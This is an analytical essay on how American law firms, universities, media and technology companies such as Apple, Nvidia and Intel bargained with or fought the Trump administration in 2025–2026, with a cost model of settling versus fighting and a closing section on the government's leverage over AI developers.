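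Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been politically biased and that Meta had been removing too much ordinary debate. He had already told Congress in August 2024 that he regretted how Meta had responded to the Biden administration's pressure over Covid posts. By his account, Meta was undoing an earlier accommodation. But he also said in the January announcement that he wanted to work with Trump against foreign governments that regulate American platforms, so he was hoping for something in return.

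In October 2025 the White House published a list of donors to the ballroom that Trump was building in place of the East Wing. At the time, he expected the ballroom to cost about $300 million. The list included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft but gave no amounts. Google's $22 million contribution is known only because it was part of YouTube's settlement. Voters can't look up a company's gift to the ballroom the way they can look up its political committee's donations to a senator.

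### Apple and the chip tariff

Apple makes most of its iPhones in China and India, so Trump's tariffs threatened its main product. In February 2025 the company promised to spend $500 billion in the United States over four years. In April the administration exempted smartphones and computers from its highest new tariffs on China, but in May Trump threatened a 25% tariff on iPhones made abroad.

On 6 August Cook went to the Oval Office and raised the promise to $600 billion. He also gave Trump an engraved glass disc on a base of 24-carat gold. At the same event Trump announced a tariff of about 100% on imported chips and said companies building in the United States, including Apple, would be exempt.

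Some of the $600 billion was money Apple would have spent anyway, because the total includes purchases from American suppliers. In 2021 the company had already pledged $430 billion over five years. On paper, the new promise raises annual spending from $86 billion to $150 billion, although nobody outside Apple can easily check it. Trump had been demanding that Apple assemble iPhones in America, but the company did not promise to do so.

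During the tariff talks, Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also asked Cook to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Long Yue (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Neither side mentioned the request in public. The government took its stake in Intel that same month. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple would make chips with Intel, and he boasted in the same post that the government's shares were now worth $60 billion (CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*). Apple had a business reason to agree, since it relied on factories in Taiwan for its most advanced chips, but a government that regulates Apple and owns a large stake in Intel is not a neutral adviser on which supplier to use.

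The exemption probably didn't save Apple much. The 100% tariff had not taken effect by January 2026, when Trump instead imposed a 25% duty on some chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes these as a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States. Consumer electronics are exempt whoever makes them, according to the Scioto Post, an Ohio news site, so Apple's rivals got the same treatment without a similar gift. Apple's promise may still help protect it from later tariffs, because the January duty was only the first phase of the administration's plan for chips. Industry lobbying, including Apple's, may also have helped keep the duty narrow.

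### Nvidia and AMD pay for export licences

Nvidia designed a weaker AI chip, the H20, to stay within the Biden administration's limits on sales to China. In early April 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported that the White House shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner. But on 9 April the government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

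In July the administration promised to grant the licences. Officials described this as part of a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, so Huang's lobbying may not have been the main reason. But the administration issued the licences only in August, after Huang met Trump again and agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Trump told reporters he had first asked for 20%. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same terms for its China chip.

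The government published no legal basis for the payment. Nvidia's finance chief told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had issued no regulation requiring it (Fortune (2025)). The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the export-control law of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. The government could argue that the chips are made in Taiwan and need not be shipped from an American state, or that the companies agreed to pay. The second argument would make the ban on fees largely ineffective, since almost any exporter would agree to pay if it would otherwise be denied a licence.

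The payment also weakens the security argument for the controls, much as Paul Weiss's promise of free legal work weakened the claim that its lawyers were a security risk. Paying 15% doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. The administration's best answer is that the H20 was an old product, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology instead of Huawei's. That is a reasonable argument for allowing the sales, but not for taking a share of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

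In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the sales. Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that Trump "started at 50 percent", that he himself suggested 15%, and that he accepted when Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us". The public record still gives few details of how they settled on the price. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times.

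By then the administration had found a stronger legal form for the payment. The licence requires every H200 to pass through the United States for inspection before it goes to China. The January 2026 proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Nvidia told investors that its China-bound chips therefore owe the 25% duty when they enter the country. In form, this is an import tariff rather than a charge on exports or a licence fee. A court might look past the form, since the chips only enter because the licence requires it, but somebody would have to sue first, and Nvidia, the obvious plaintiff, wants to keep its licences.

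Nvidia has sold far fewer H200s to China than the headlines suggested. By late April 2026 it had no revenue from licensed H200s, and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). The obstacle was Beijing rather than Washington. The US official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, and the department eventually cleared nearly 580,000 chips. But Beijing let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent only in August, one permit at a time, and most of each company's allowance has to stay outside mainland China (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

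Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is about half of what it earned from the H20 in the quarter when the controls began. A 25% duty on those sales would come to about $600 million, but paying for Trump's permission to export did not guarantee that China would buy the chips.

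### The government's stake in Intel

Intel's case began with a threat, so it resembles a settlement more than Apple's or Nvidia's does. Intel was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. In November 2024 it signed a contract for up to $7.8 billion, payable as it reached construction and production milestones. It also had a separate award of up to $3 billion to make chips for the military. Its finance chief called the main contract "ironclad" that December. By spring 2025 Lutnick was hinting that he might withhold promised grants, and Intel was warning investors that it did not know when the government would pay.

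On 7 August 2025 Trump called Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "highly conflicted" and demanded that he resign. Lichtenberg links the demand to a letter from Senator Tom Cotton about Tan's investments in Chinese companies (*Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation*, 2025). Cotton had reason for concern, because Tan had previously run Cadence, a design-software company that had just pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Tan told staff that there was "misinformation" about his record and that the board supported him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel CEO Says Has Board Support as Trump Calls for Resignation* (2025).

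Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August. Trump later said that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. Over the next eleven days, Intel's board met three times, and a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, phoned the company's finance chief. He warned him against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to the company's notes. Shapiro acknowledged that the directors could refuse, but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. The directors recorded that the proposed terms were not attractive and approved a deal two days later. WIRED reported on these documents, and *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises them.

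Under the agreement, Intel issued 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, and the government paid $5.7 billion from the CHIPS contract and $3.2 billion from the military award. That was about $20.47 a share, when the market price was nearly $25. The government can buy a further 4.9% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factories by August 2030. The government must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions.

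A shareholder has challenged the deal in court. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, argues that no law allows the Commerce Department to take shares in return for a CHIPS grant, and that Intel received only money it was already owed. He also objects that Intel took its legal advice from Skadden, which had its own deal with Trump. He argues that the voting clause gave the directors a personal reason to agree, because it protects them from other shareholders.

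His claim that Intel got nothing is overstated. By June 2025 the company had received $2.2 billion under the CHIPS contract and was owed another $850 million. The rest depended on future milestones, and Intel had just slowed construction in Ohio. The agreement released the money early and cancelled most of those obligations as far as the law allowed. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms. A federal court is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

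The money probably did help Intel. SoftBank invested $2 billion in the company that August, and Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in September. Intel's executives say they would have had to cut spending sharply without these investments and the government's cash. The government's shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). Even the lower figure is well over twice what the government paid out, which is the administration's best evidence that taxpayers did better from the deal than they would have from a plain grant.

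But the government now both owns shares in Intel and regulates it. Long Yue reports that Tan travels to Washington about once a month to see Commerce officials, and that Intel's finance chief briefs the department's senior chip official every quarter. The administration has made similar deals with other companies. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under Biden, counts about 30 government investment deals in companies. She welcomes the shareholder lawsuit as a check that Congress has failed to provide.

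### Antitrust cases and the tariff ruling

Google and Meta faced antitrust cases that could have broken them up, so they had more to gain from ending those cases than from almost any tariff exemption. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump to stop the FTC's case against Meta and had eventually raised his settlement offer to nearly $1 billion. The agency wanted at least $18 billion, and the trial went ahead. The government also continued its major monopoly cases against the other large companies.

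| Company | Case | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | FTC, over Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won in November 2025; the FTC appealed in January 2026 |
| Google | Justice Department, over internet search | A judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser in September 2025; the department appealed |
| Google | Justice Department, over advertising technology | The department asked a judge to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange |
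| Apple | Justice Department, over smartphones | A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025 |
| Amazon | FTC, over its treatment of sellers | The FTC kept the case going, and a judge set a trial for February 2027 |

In September 2025 the FTC also collected $2.5 billion from Amazon in a separate case about Prime subscriptions. Judging by these cases, the administration does not appear to have given up antitrust enforcement in exchange for the companies' presence at the inauguration. Many Republicans distrust these companies, and states had joined the suits against Google, Apple and Amazon, so those suits would have continued even if the federal government had withdrawn.

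A company that hires well-connected lobbyists to complete a merger may get further than one that relies on general gestures of goodwill to end a large case. In June 2025, days before trial, the Justice Department settled its lawsuit against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE) $14 billion purchase of a rival, Juniper Networks. HPE had hired lobbyists close to Trump. The department then fired two of its senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that lobbyists had corrupted the process. The department denied this and said the settlement served national security.

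Courting the president works better for tariffs and export licences, because he can grant relief without a judge's approval, but the benefit is smaller than it seems. The exemption for smartphones and computers in April 2025 covered every manufacturer, and Apple still paid about $800 million in tariffs in the following quarter. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law did not authorise any of the tariffs Trump had imposed under it. The ruling gave companies with no access to the White House the same benefit as Apple. The plaintiffs included a maker of educational toys, a wine importer and several states, but none of the largest technology companies.

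The April exemption mainly gave Apple about ten months of lower tariffs, a large saving for a company that ships millions of phones a month. The ruling did not affect the chip duty, which rests on a different statute. It is very hard to tell how much Cook's lobbying contributed to the April relief, because expensive iPhones would have been unpopular whatever Apple had done.

Nvidia's experience also shows that agreeing to an initial payment does little to limit what the government asks for later. The government's share rose from 15% to 25% when the company wanted to sell a better chip, and Huang told Congress that Nvidia would "of course comply" if officials asked for the same share of its more advanced Blackwell chips. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia. A few days earlier, the company's board had reinstated Huang, who had resigned after reports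 about his private life raised security concerns. The board voted hours after Trump called for his return, though it had also held its own discussions and conducted an assessment involving senior officials (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

### Is this ordinary lobbying?

Executives have a reasonable defence. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and a chief executive who let a tariff double the price of the main product to make a point about constitutional government might deserve to be fired. The same companies also deal with governments in Beijing and Brussels whose policies they dislike. Cook successfully lobbied Trump over tariffs during Trump's first term, and few people thought it scandalous. A White House spokesman said in a statement quoted by TipRanks that the White House speaks to business leaders all the time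 and that only the interest of the American people guides Trump's decisions.

This defence is strongest for Apple, which mostly promised to invest in its own business and asked for relief from a real threat. It is weaker for a gift to a building project that the president cares about personally, because such a gift helps the company only if it improves his opinion of the company. Shareholders would also have a fair complaint if directors gave away 9.9% of the company partly to protect their own positions. It is up to the Delaware court to decide whether Intel's directors did this.

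Intel's history shows how the cases of 2025 depart from normal practice. The company stood to make billions from the CHIPS Act and lobbied hard for it, and its then chief executive was Biden's guest at the 2022 State of the Union address. But Congress debated and passed the law in public, its terms also applied to Intel's competitors, and Intel then signed a contract that specified what it had to build to be paid. In 2025, Intel gave the government a tenth of the company in exchange for money from its CHIPS Act awards, in a deal that its directors approved within eleven days of Tan's visit to the White House. When Intel announced the agreement, it warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that the transaction was void.

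## Why most institutions settled, and what settling bought

Paul Weiss had much the same legal claim as Perkins Coie, and CBS had a better defence than ABC, but both Paul Weiss and CBS settled. Across the four sectors, the strength of an institution's case is a fairly weak predictor of whether it fought. Better predictors are how quickly the government could hurt the institution and how much of its business depended on official goodwill.

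In *Trump Administration's Attacks on the Press, Universities, and Law Firms*, Papandrea (2026) finds five weaknesses in all three sectors. The first is money, and the others are uncertain law, the fear each attack creates in other institutions, a weaker commitment to free speech than the institutions profess, and their failure to act together. Most of this applies to large technology companies too, although nobody expected them to defend free speech as a newspaper would.

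| Sector | Main lever | Speed of harm | Dependence on government | Legal strength | Response | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Executive orders aimed at clients, clearances and access | Days | Mostly indirect, through clients with federal contracts | Very strong, except on clearances | Nine settled, four sued | Four injunctions, under appeal; agencies asked some settlers for free work |
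| Universities | Research grants | Immediate for cash, months for laboratories | Heavy and direct | Strong on speech and procedure, doubtful on which court can restore grants | Seven signed agreements, Harvard sued | Most frozen money restored to both groups; new demands on both |
| Media companies | The president's lawsuits, merger and licence reviews | Months | High for station owners, low for newspapers | Mostly strong | Five paid, three news organisations fought | Paramount got its merger; ABC faces early licence reviews; one suit dismissed and two continuing |
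| Large technology companies | Tariffs, export licences, antitrust cases | Weeks for tariffs, years for antitrust | High for makers of chips and phones | Strong against some tariffs and fees | Gifts, investment pledges, revenue shares, Intel's stock | Some relief, often shared with rivals; antitrust cases continued |

A court blocked most of the Perkins Coie order only six days after Trump signed it, but the firm had already lost clients. Law firms are fragile because they own so little. Lat points out in *Trump Executive Orders Expose—And Exploit—Biglaw Vulnerability* that their main assets are lawyers, who can work somewhere else the next week. Harvard waited almost five months for its ruling, but it could better withstand the delay because it had a large endowment and its laboratories could not quickly move to a rival.

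Settling usually ended the immediate threat, but it gave no institution lasting protection. The ABA argued in its lawsuit that "the president can change his mind at any time" (quoted in Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over*). A settlement's value therefore depends largely on how likely he is to do so.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a firm can settle today at a cost of C. With probability q, the government returns a year later with another demand of the same size, and it keeps returning with the same probability until a year passes without a demand. A cost next year counts for less than the same cost today, so the firm multiplies it by a discount factor, d. In today's terms, the firm expects to pay C now, dqC next year, (dq)²C the year after, and so on, for a total of C/(1 − dq).

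If the firm fights, it gets court relief in time to keep its clients with probability p. Otherwise it loses a share f of its revenue, R, so the expected cost of fighting is (1 − p) × f × R.

Suppose a firm has revenue of $2 billion and can settle for $40 million, the amount Paul Weiss pledged. Suppose also that f is 0.25, roughly the share of revenue that Perkins Coie got from its fifteen largest clients, p is 0.8 and d is 0.9. Fighting then costs 0.2 × 0.25 × $2 billion, or $100 million. Settling costs $73 million if q is 0.5 and $211 million if q is 0.9. The two options cost the same when q is 0.67.

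These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knew the real values in March 2025. But they show how two sensible managing partners could face the same threat and disagree. One thinks a deal will probably close the matter, while the other expects the government back most years. The result is also very sensitive to the chance of winning in time:

| Chance of timely relief (p) | Expected cost of fighting | Fighting is cheaper if q is above |
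|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $250 million | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | $100 million | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | $50 million | 0.22 |

When Paul Weiss settled, the only court ruling was one judge's temporary order. A cautious partner might have put p at 0.5, which makes settling cheaper unless a new demand is almost certain every year. By the end of June 2025, four judges had ruled for four firms, and a firm facing a new executive order would have had good reason to fight. Trump has not targeted another law firm since those rulings, according to *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (Strom, 2026).

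The formula for settling has two faults. It assumes that a year without a new demand ends the demands permanently, which makes settling look better than it is. It also allows demands to continue forever, although Trump's term ends in January 2029, which makes settling look worse than it is. If a new demand could instead come in each of three further years, with an independent probability q each time, the break-even point would be 0.62, so the two faults nearly cancel.

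A more serious problem is that demands can grow, as those on Nvidia did. Harvard's talks stalled in February 2026 after Trump raised his demand from $200 million to $1 billion, according to a *New York Times* report that Papandrea cites. If each new demand in the original model were 25% larger than the last, fighting would become cheaper than settling at a q of 0.53.

The model also understates the drawbacks of fighting. Even a firm that wins loses some clients before the judge rules, and it has to pay its own lawyers. Winning may not end the pressure either, as Harvard found. But the model also leaves out the harm that settling does to an institution's independence and reputation, and the benefit to others when one institution fights and wins. Perkins Coie bore the risk alone, but its victory made it safer for other firms to refuse.

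### Why the institutions did not refuse together

The share of revenue at risk depends on what other firms do. If every large firm had refused to negotiate, a defence contractor worried about the Perkins Coie order would have had nowhere safer to take its legal work. If that had reduced the share at risk from 25% to 5%, fighting would have cost each firm $20 million on average, half the price of a settlement.

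But such a pact is hard to keep. A firm that settles while the others hold out becomes the safe choice for worried contractors. It pays $40 million instead of $20 million, but it comes out ahead if the clients it wins from its rivals are worth more than the extra $20 million. A firm that expects its rivals to reason this way has even more reason to settle first, because the last firm still refusing faces the government alone.

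Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that other firms were "aggressively soliciting our clients and recruiting our attorneys" while the executive order against the firm was in force (Scheiber, 2025, *Why Big Law Firms Aren’t Standing Together Against Trump’s Assault*). Paul Weiss had built much of its own business this way. In 2011 it took about half a dozen lawyers from a competitor, along with the private-equity firm Apollo's work. The Yale law professor John Morley compares the collapse of a law firm to a bank run, since each partner who leaves gives the others a reason to go.

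Lawyers who handle mergers are especially mobile. Since 2018, about 5,700 deal-making partners at the hundred highest-grossing American firms have changed employers, compared with about 2,600 litigators, according to recruiters' data in Scheiber's article. Firms that rely on mergers therefore had another reason to settle.

Attempts to organise the profession in 2025 attracted many small firms but almost no large ones. Balls & Strikes' *BigLaw Is Always a Business First* reported early on that several hundred people had signed a letter defending lawyers' independence, but no big firm had. Hundreds of firms then signed a joint brief supporting the firms that had sued, but almost none of the country's largest or most profitable firms did. In the weeks after the first orders, firms disagreed about whether to fight together, fight separately or negotiate, according to ABA Journal's *Big law firms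 slowing recruiting and hiring amid changing political landscape*.

The largest firms did cooperate once, to settle. Kirkland & Ellis proposed a coalition to firms that had received the EEOC's letters about hiring, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (2025). Three firms joined and several declined. The four then pledged $125 million each, about three times what Paul Weiss had promised on its own, so acting together did not get them a discount. The bargain may still have been sensible, since the EEOC dropped its investigations and none of the four received an executive order.

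By the time of the appeal, supporting the firms that had sued was less risky. On 3 April 2026, 842 law firms filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026), which argues that the orders were meant to intimidate firms of every size. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Twenty-Seven Bar Associations and Lawyer Membership Associations* (2026), filed the same day, says that firms have strong incentives to make a deal before an order arrives. A joint brief protects its signatories because a president can hardly issue 842 executive orders, but clients can still move their work to other firms.

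Universities were better at acting together when the administration treated them all alike. University associations, several individual universities and a group of states sued over a plan to cap NIH payments towards research overheads, and won a permanent injunction, as Papandrea notes. Most universities rejected the compact they received in October 2025. No comparable alliance formed around Columbia in March 2025. Officials had singled it out, and other universities could still hope to avoid the same treatment by staying quiet. The administration's approach therefore probably worked in large part because it bargained with one institution at a time.

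### Research on the aftermath

The best data on staffing cover 14 law firms. SurePoint, which tracks legal hiring, counted the lawyers in their US offices on 1 March and 8 September 2025. Lat reports in *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny* that headcount fell by an average of 4.9% at the nine firms that had settled and 2.8% at five firms that Trump had targeted but that did not settle. Headcount at the country's hundred largest firms fell by an average of 1.7%.

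Lat warns against treating this as proof that the deals drove lawyers away. A&O Shearman shrank by 10%, but it had recently merged and had announced cuts to its partnership before Trump was elected. Cadwalader shrank by 11%. Without those two, a simple average for the firms that settled would be about 3.3%, close to the figure for the firms that made no deal. Perkins Coie lost 8% of its lawyers despite winning in court, and Milbank grew by 5% despite settling.

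Paul Weiss is the clearest case of a firm losing people after a deal. More than 260 lawyers left in the year to March 2026, 70% more than in the previous year, and hiring fell by about a quarter, according to SurePoint data in Strom's column. Most were associates, junior lawyers whose departures attract little attention. Paul Weiss was the first firm to settle and received the most criticism, so it is probably a poor guide to the other eight firms that settled.

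The deals seem to have had a larger effect on who sues the government. Reuters searched federal court records for lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging agencies' decisions. The 50 highest-earning firms represented plaintiffs in about 3% of the 865 cases filed in the first months of Trump's second term, down from almost 9% of 3,400 in his first. In immigration cases, the share handled by the top 100 firms fell from 2.5% to 0.6%. *The Washington Post* found a steeper fall in cases challenging Trump's executive orders. Large firms represented plaintiffs in 15% of these between January and mid-September 2025, compared with roughly 75% in the same period of 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* (2025).

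These percentages exaggerate the retreat somewhat. Many more people were suing the government in 2025, so a firm that took as many cases as before would still have had a smaller share. By a rough calculation from the Reuters figures, the top 50 firms joined about 75 such lawsuits a year in the first term and were on course for about 50 in the first year of the second. The number of lawsuits they joined fell by about a third, while their share fell by two-thirds. Reuters also identified firms by the email addresses of the lawyers named in court, so its count missed any help given in secret. A legal charity in Washington said at least three firms had agreed to do research for it only if it kept their names confidential.

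But secret help is worth less to the client. Elizabeth Oyer, the Justice Department's pardon attorney, says officials fired her for refusing to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights. She spent a weekend calling lawyers before she testified to Congress. Many offered support privately, but none would sit behind her at the hearing, according to an interview that Papandrea quotes.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveyed 113 elite lawyers, 193 law professors and 21 federal judges in February and March 2026 for *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump's second term* (2026). Nearly one in five of the elite lawyers said fear of the government had often affected which clients their firms took, and almost none said the same about the Biden years. But 82% of these lawyers were legal liberals by the survey's definition, and people who dislike a president may be quicker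 to blame him for a firm's caution. The organisers also say their samples may not represent the profession.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring what economists wrote. It covers 28,081 working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists circulate working papers before journals review them, so their dates are close to the time of writing. In early 2025 the press published a list of words, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis", that federal agencies were using to flag research. Rohner and colleagues used a language model to find papers whose abstracts used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment. They compared authors at universities that depend heavily on federal research money with authors at universities that depend on it less.

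After the list appeared, the share of papers with such content fell by about 2.5 percentage points at the heavily dependent universities, relative to the others. Only about 11% of papers in the sample have such content, so the drop is substantial. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned one of these topics, which suggests that some economists changed their subject as well as their vocabulary.

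Lost grants probably don't explain the result. Fewer than a fifth of the American papers acknowledge money from any federal agency, and excluding them barely changes the estimate. Rohner and colleagues conclude that self-censorship is the more likely cause. The statistical evidence is not overwhelming. The main comparison shows a 2.7-point drop, a result chance alone would produce about one time in forty. When they classify each author by their own university instead of the whole team's, the drop shrinks to 1.2 points and is no longer statistically significant. Still, nobody had threatened most of these economists or asked them to sign anything.

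Investors expected political alignment to pay off. Koch and Schiereck's *How CEO donations drive stock prices* finds that in the five days after the 2024 election, shares in companies whose chief executives gave mainly to Republicans outperformed those whose chief executives gave mainly to Democrats by 3.5 percentage points, after adjusting for the wider market. Because this reflects expectations before Trump took office, it can't show whether settling paid off. The gap may also arise because Republican executives run more companies in industries that gain from Republican policies.

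### Were the institutions that sued a special group?

All four law firms that sued won, but a firm that had not yet received an order could not have counted on the same result. Trump formally targeted six firms, including Covington & Burling, whose lawyers lost their security clearances under a February 2025 memorandum described in *Ethics & Independence in Trump's War on Big Law*. Four of the six sued, Paul Weiss made a deal, and Covington did neither. The other eight deals were pre-emptive, made by firms that Trump had not formally targeted.

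A firm facing an executive order could show a judge Trump's written reasons, but Skadden and Milbank had only rumours and a letter about hiring. A judge might well have told them it was too early to sue. For a firm in that position, the chance of timely relief was much lower than 0.8, and if it waited for an order, it risked a first week like Perkins Coie's.

Exposure to regulators explains whether media companies settled better than the strength of the cases against them does. ABC faced a riskier case than the other companies that settled, but it also had an unselfish reason to avoid a trial. According to press reports that Papandrea cites, it feared that an appeal might give the Supreme Court a chance to overturn *New York Times v. Sullivan*.

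The government also chose whom to threaten, and presumably preferred targets that looked likely to give in or whose surrender would attract attention. Institutions that quietly refused or granted informal requests are missing from the record. For these reasons, the success rate of the institutions that sued is not a safe estimate of the odds for those that didn't.

It is also hard to know what the firms avoided by settling. Trump stopped issuing orders against firms after the courts ruled, so they may have settled to avoid orders that would never have come. Or he may have stopped partly because nine firms had already settled. Meanwhile, the appeal has kept the threat alive. *US presidency* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Lauren Stiller Rikleen, whose lawyers' group filed a brief against the orders, as saying that Trump's "entire history of litigation is to use time to his advantage".

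### Democratic erosion, rational bargaining or overdue correction

Many political scientists see these settlements as part of a pattern seen in other countries. In a competitive authoritarian system, parties still contest real elections, but the government uses tax offices, regulators and prosecutors to punish opponents. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) argue in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* that the United States has entered a competitive authoritarian phase. In such a system, the government doesn't have to close newspapers or jail many opponents, because most owners, donors and lawyers decide that opposing it would do them too much harm.

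In April 2026, 18 scholars asked the appeals court to uphold the rulings of Howell and the three other trial judges. They compared the law-firm orders with tactics that autocracies and weakening democracies use to stifle their opponents. The bar associations' brief goes further and discusses lawyers in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Those comparisons are less helpful, because no American court has jailed a lawyer for representing Trump's opponents, while Russia sent Alexei Navalny's lawyers to prison.

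The administration's many defeats complicate the erosion argument. Trial judges appointed by presidents of both parties blocked all four orders, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs, and his opponents won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* identifies important obstacles to competitive authoritarianism in America but treats the danger as very serious. Experts' ratings of American democracy have also partly recovered. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), political scientists rated it 67 out of 100 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026.

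Others see the settlements as ordinary business decisions. Above the Law's *An Apologist for Law Firm Capitulation* (2025) asks readers to imagine being the managing partner of a firm facing an order, and concludes that giving in "is not crazy". Karp told his colleagues that he had a fiduciary duty to protect their livelihoods. This account of the firms' motives is persuasive, and the cost model supports it under a wide range of assumptions. But the erosion argument holds even if everyone involved is prudent, because each firm can make a reasonable choice and still leave asylum seekers with fewer lawyers.

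A third group thinks the institutions deserved the pressure. In a study described by Reuters, Notre Dame law professor Derek Muller found that top law firms overwhelmingly took the liberal side in the briefs they filed at the Supreme Court between 2018 and 2021, especially on abortion and guns. Muller said many conservatives felt pushed out of these firms, though he also considered the legality of Trump's orders "questionable". Some university leaders also wanted reform, and Papandrea, a critic of the administration, writes that at least some universities used its threats as an excuse for changes they already wanted.

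The 34 legal conservatives in the Bright Line Watch survey of legal experts rated the rule of law about as highly in 2026 as in 2015. They thought it had declined by 2024, under Biden, and then recovered. Even so, most considered Trump's second term a greater threat to the rule of law than Biden's presidency, though one in three considered it a lesser threat.

The idea of a correction explains some of the terms fairly well. Harvard's admissions system was unlawful, and a government that enforces civil-rights law should ask whether other universities use similar methods. It is much harder to explain why correcting a law firm's hiring requires free work for the Commerce Department, or why a television network's bias calls for a payment to a presidential library. A correction should also apply to the president's friends. Campaign Legal Center's *Trump's Corrupt Transactions* (2026), a highly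 critical account by a campaign-finance watchdog, alleges that the administration gave donors government jobs and dropped federal investigations into them. Some of these allegations are inferred from timing, which rarely proves that there was a bargain.

The three explanations can each be right about a different part of what happened. Conservatives had real grievances against these institutions, and the institutions made mostly defensible choices under pressure. The administration still gained a method that later presidents can copy and use against different targets. One conservative law professor told Bright Line Watch that Biden's administration was probably the greatest threat to the rule of law in American history, and that the rule of law could be restored only by a "tit-for-tat strategy" against those responsible.

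## What the government can give or withhold from AI developers

Compared with Columbia University, frontier AI developers earn little from the federal government, and unlike CBS, they don't need a federal licence to reach the public. But federal officials have some control over the chips, electricity and foreign customers that developers need. In June 2026 the government also made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models at a few hours' notice. Meanwhile, developers were arguing with the administration and with each other about whether the law should require AI companies to test their models and report accidents.

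### Contracts, chips and power

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so it could bring in about $100 million a year, or at most 1.4% of the company's annualized revenue of about $7 billion that October. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a year's access for $1, and xAI charged them 42 cents for 18 months, presumably to get officials used to their products. Google and Microsoft have more at stake because they also sell cloud computing. They share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon and Oracle, but even that is small compared with Microsoft's annual revenue of more than $280 billion.

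The government has more leverage than these sums suggest, because developers also sell to companies that hold federal contracts, and that business is much larger. Those customers could drop a developer for the same reason that Perkins Coie's clients dropped the firm. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 threatened those sales.

The government can also influence a model's output. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Like any buyer, the government may specify the product it wants, but a developer that finds a separate federal version too expensive to maintain might apply the same specification to everyone's chatbot.

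Export rules help American developers by keeping advanced chips from their Chinese competitors. Anthropic has campaigned for stricter limits, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. This position put the company at odds with Trump and Nvidia, though it suited Anthropic's commercial interests. Developers depend on export licences more directly when they build abroad. For example, OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi can't open without licences for its chips.

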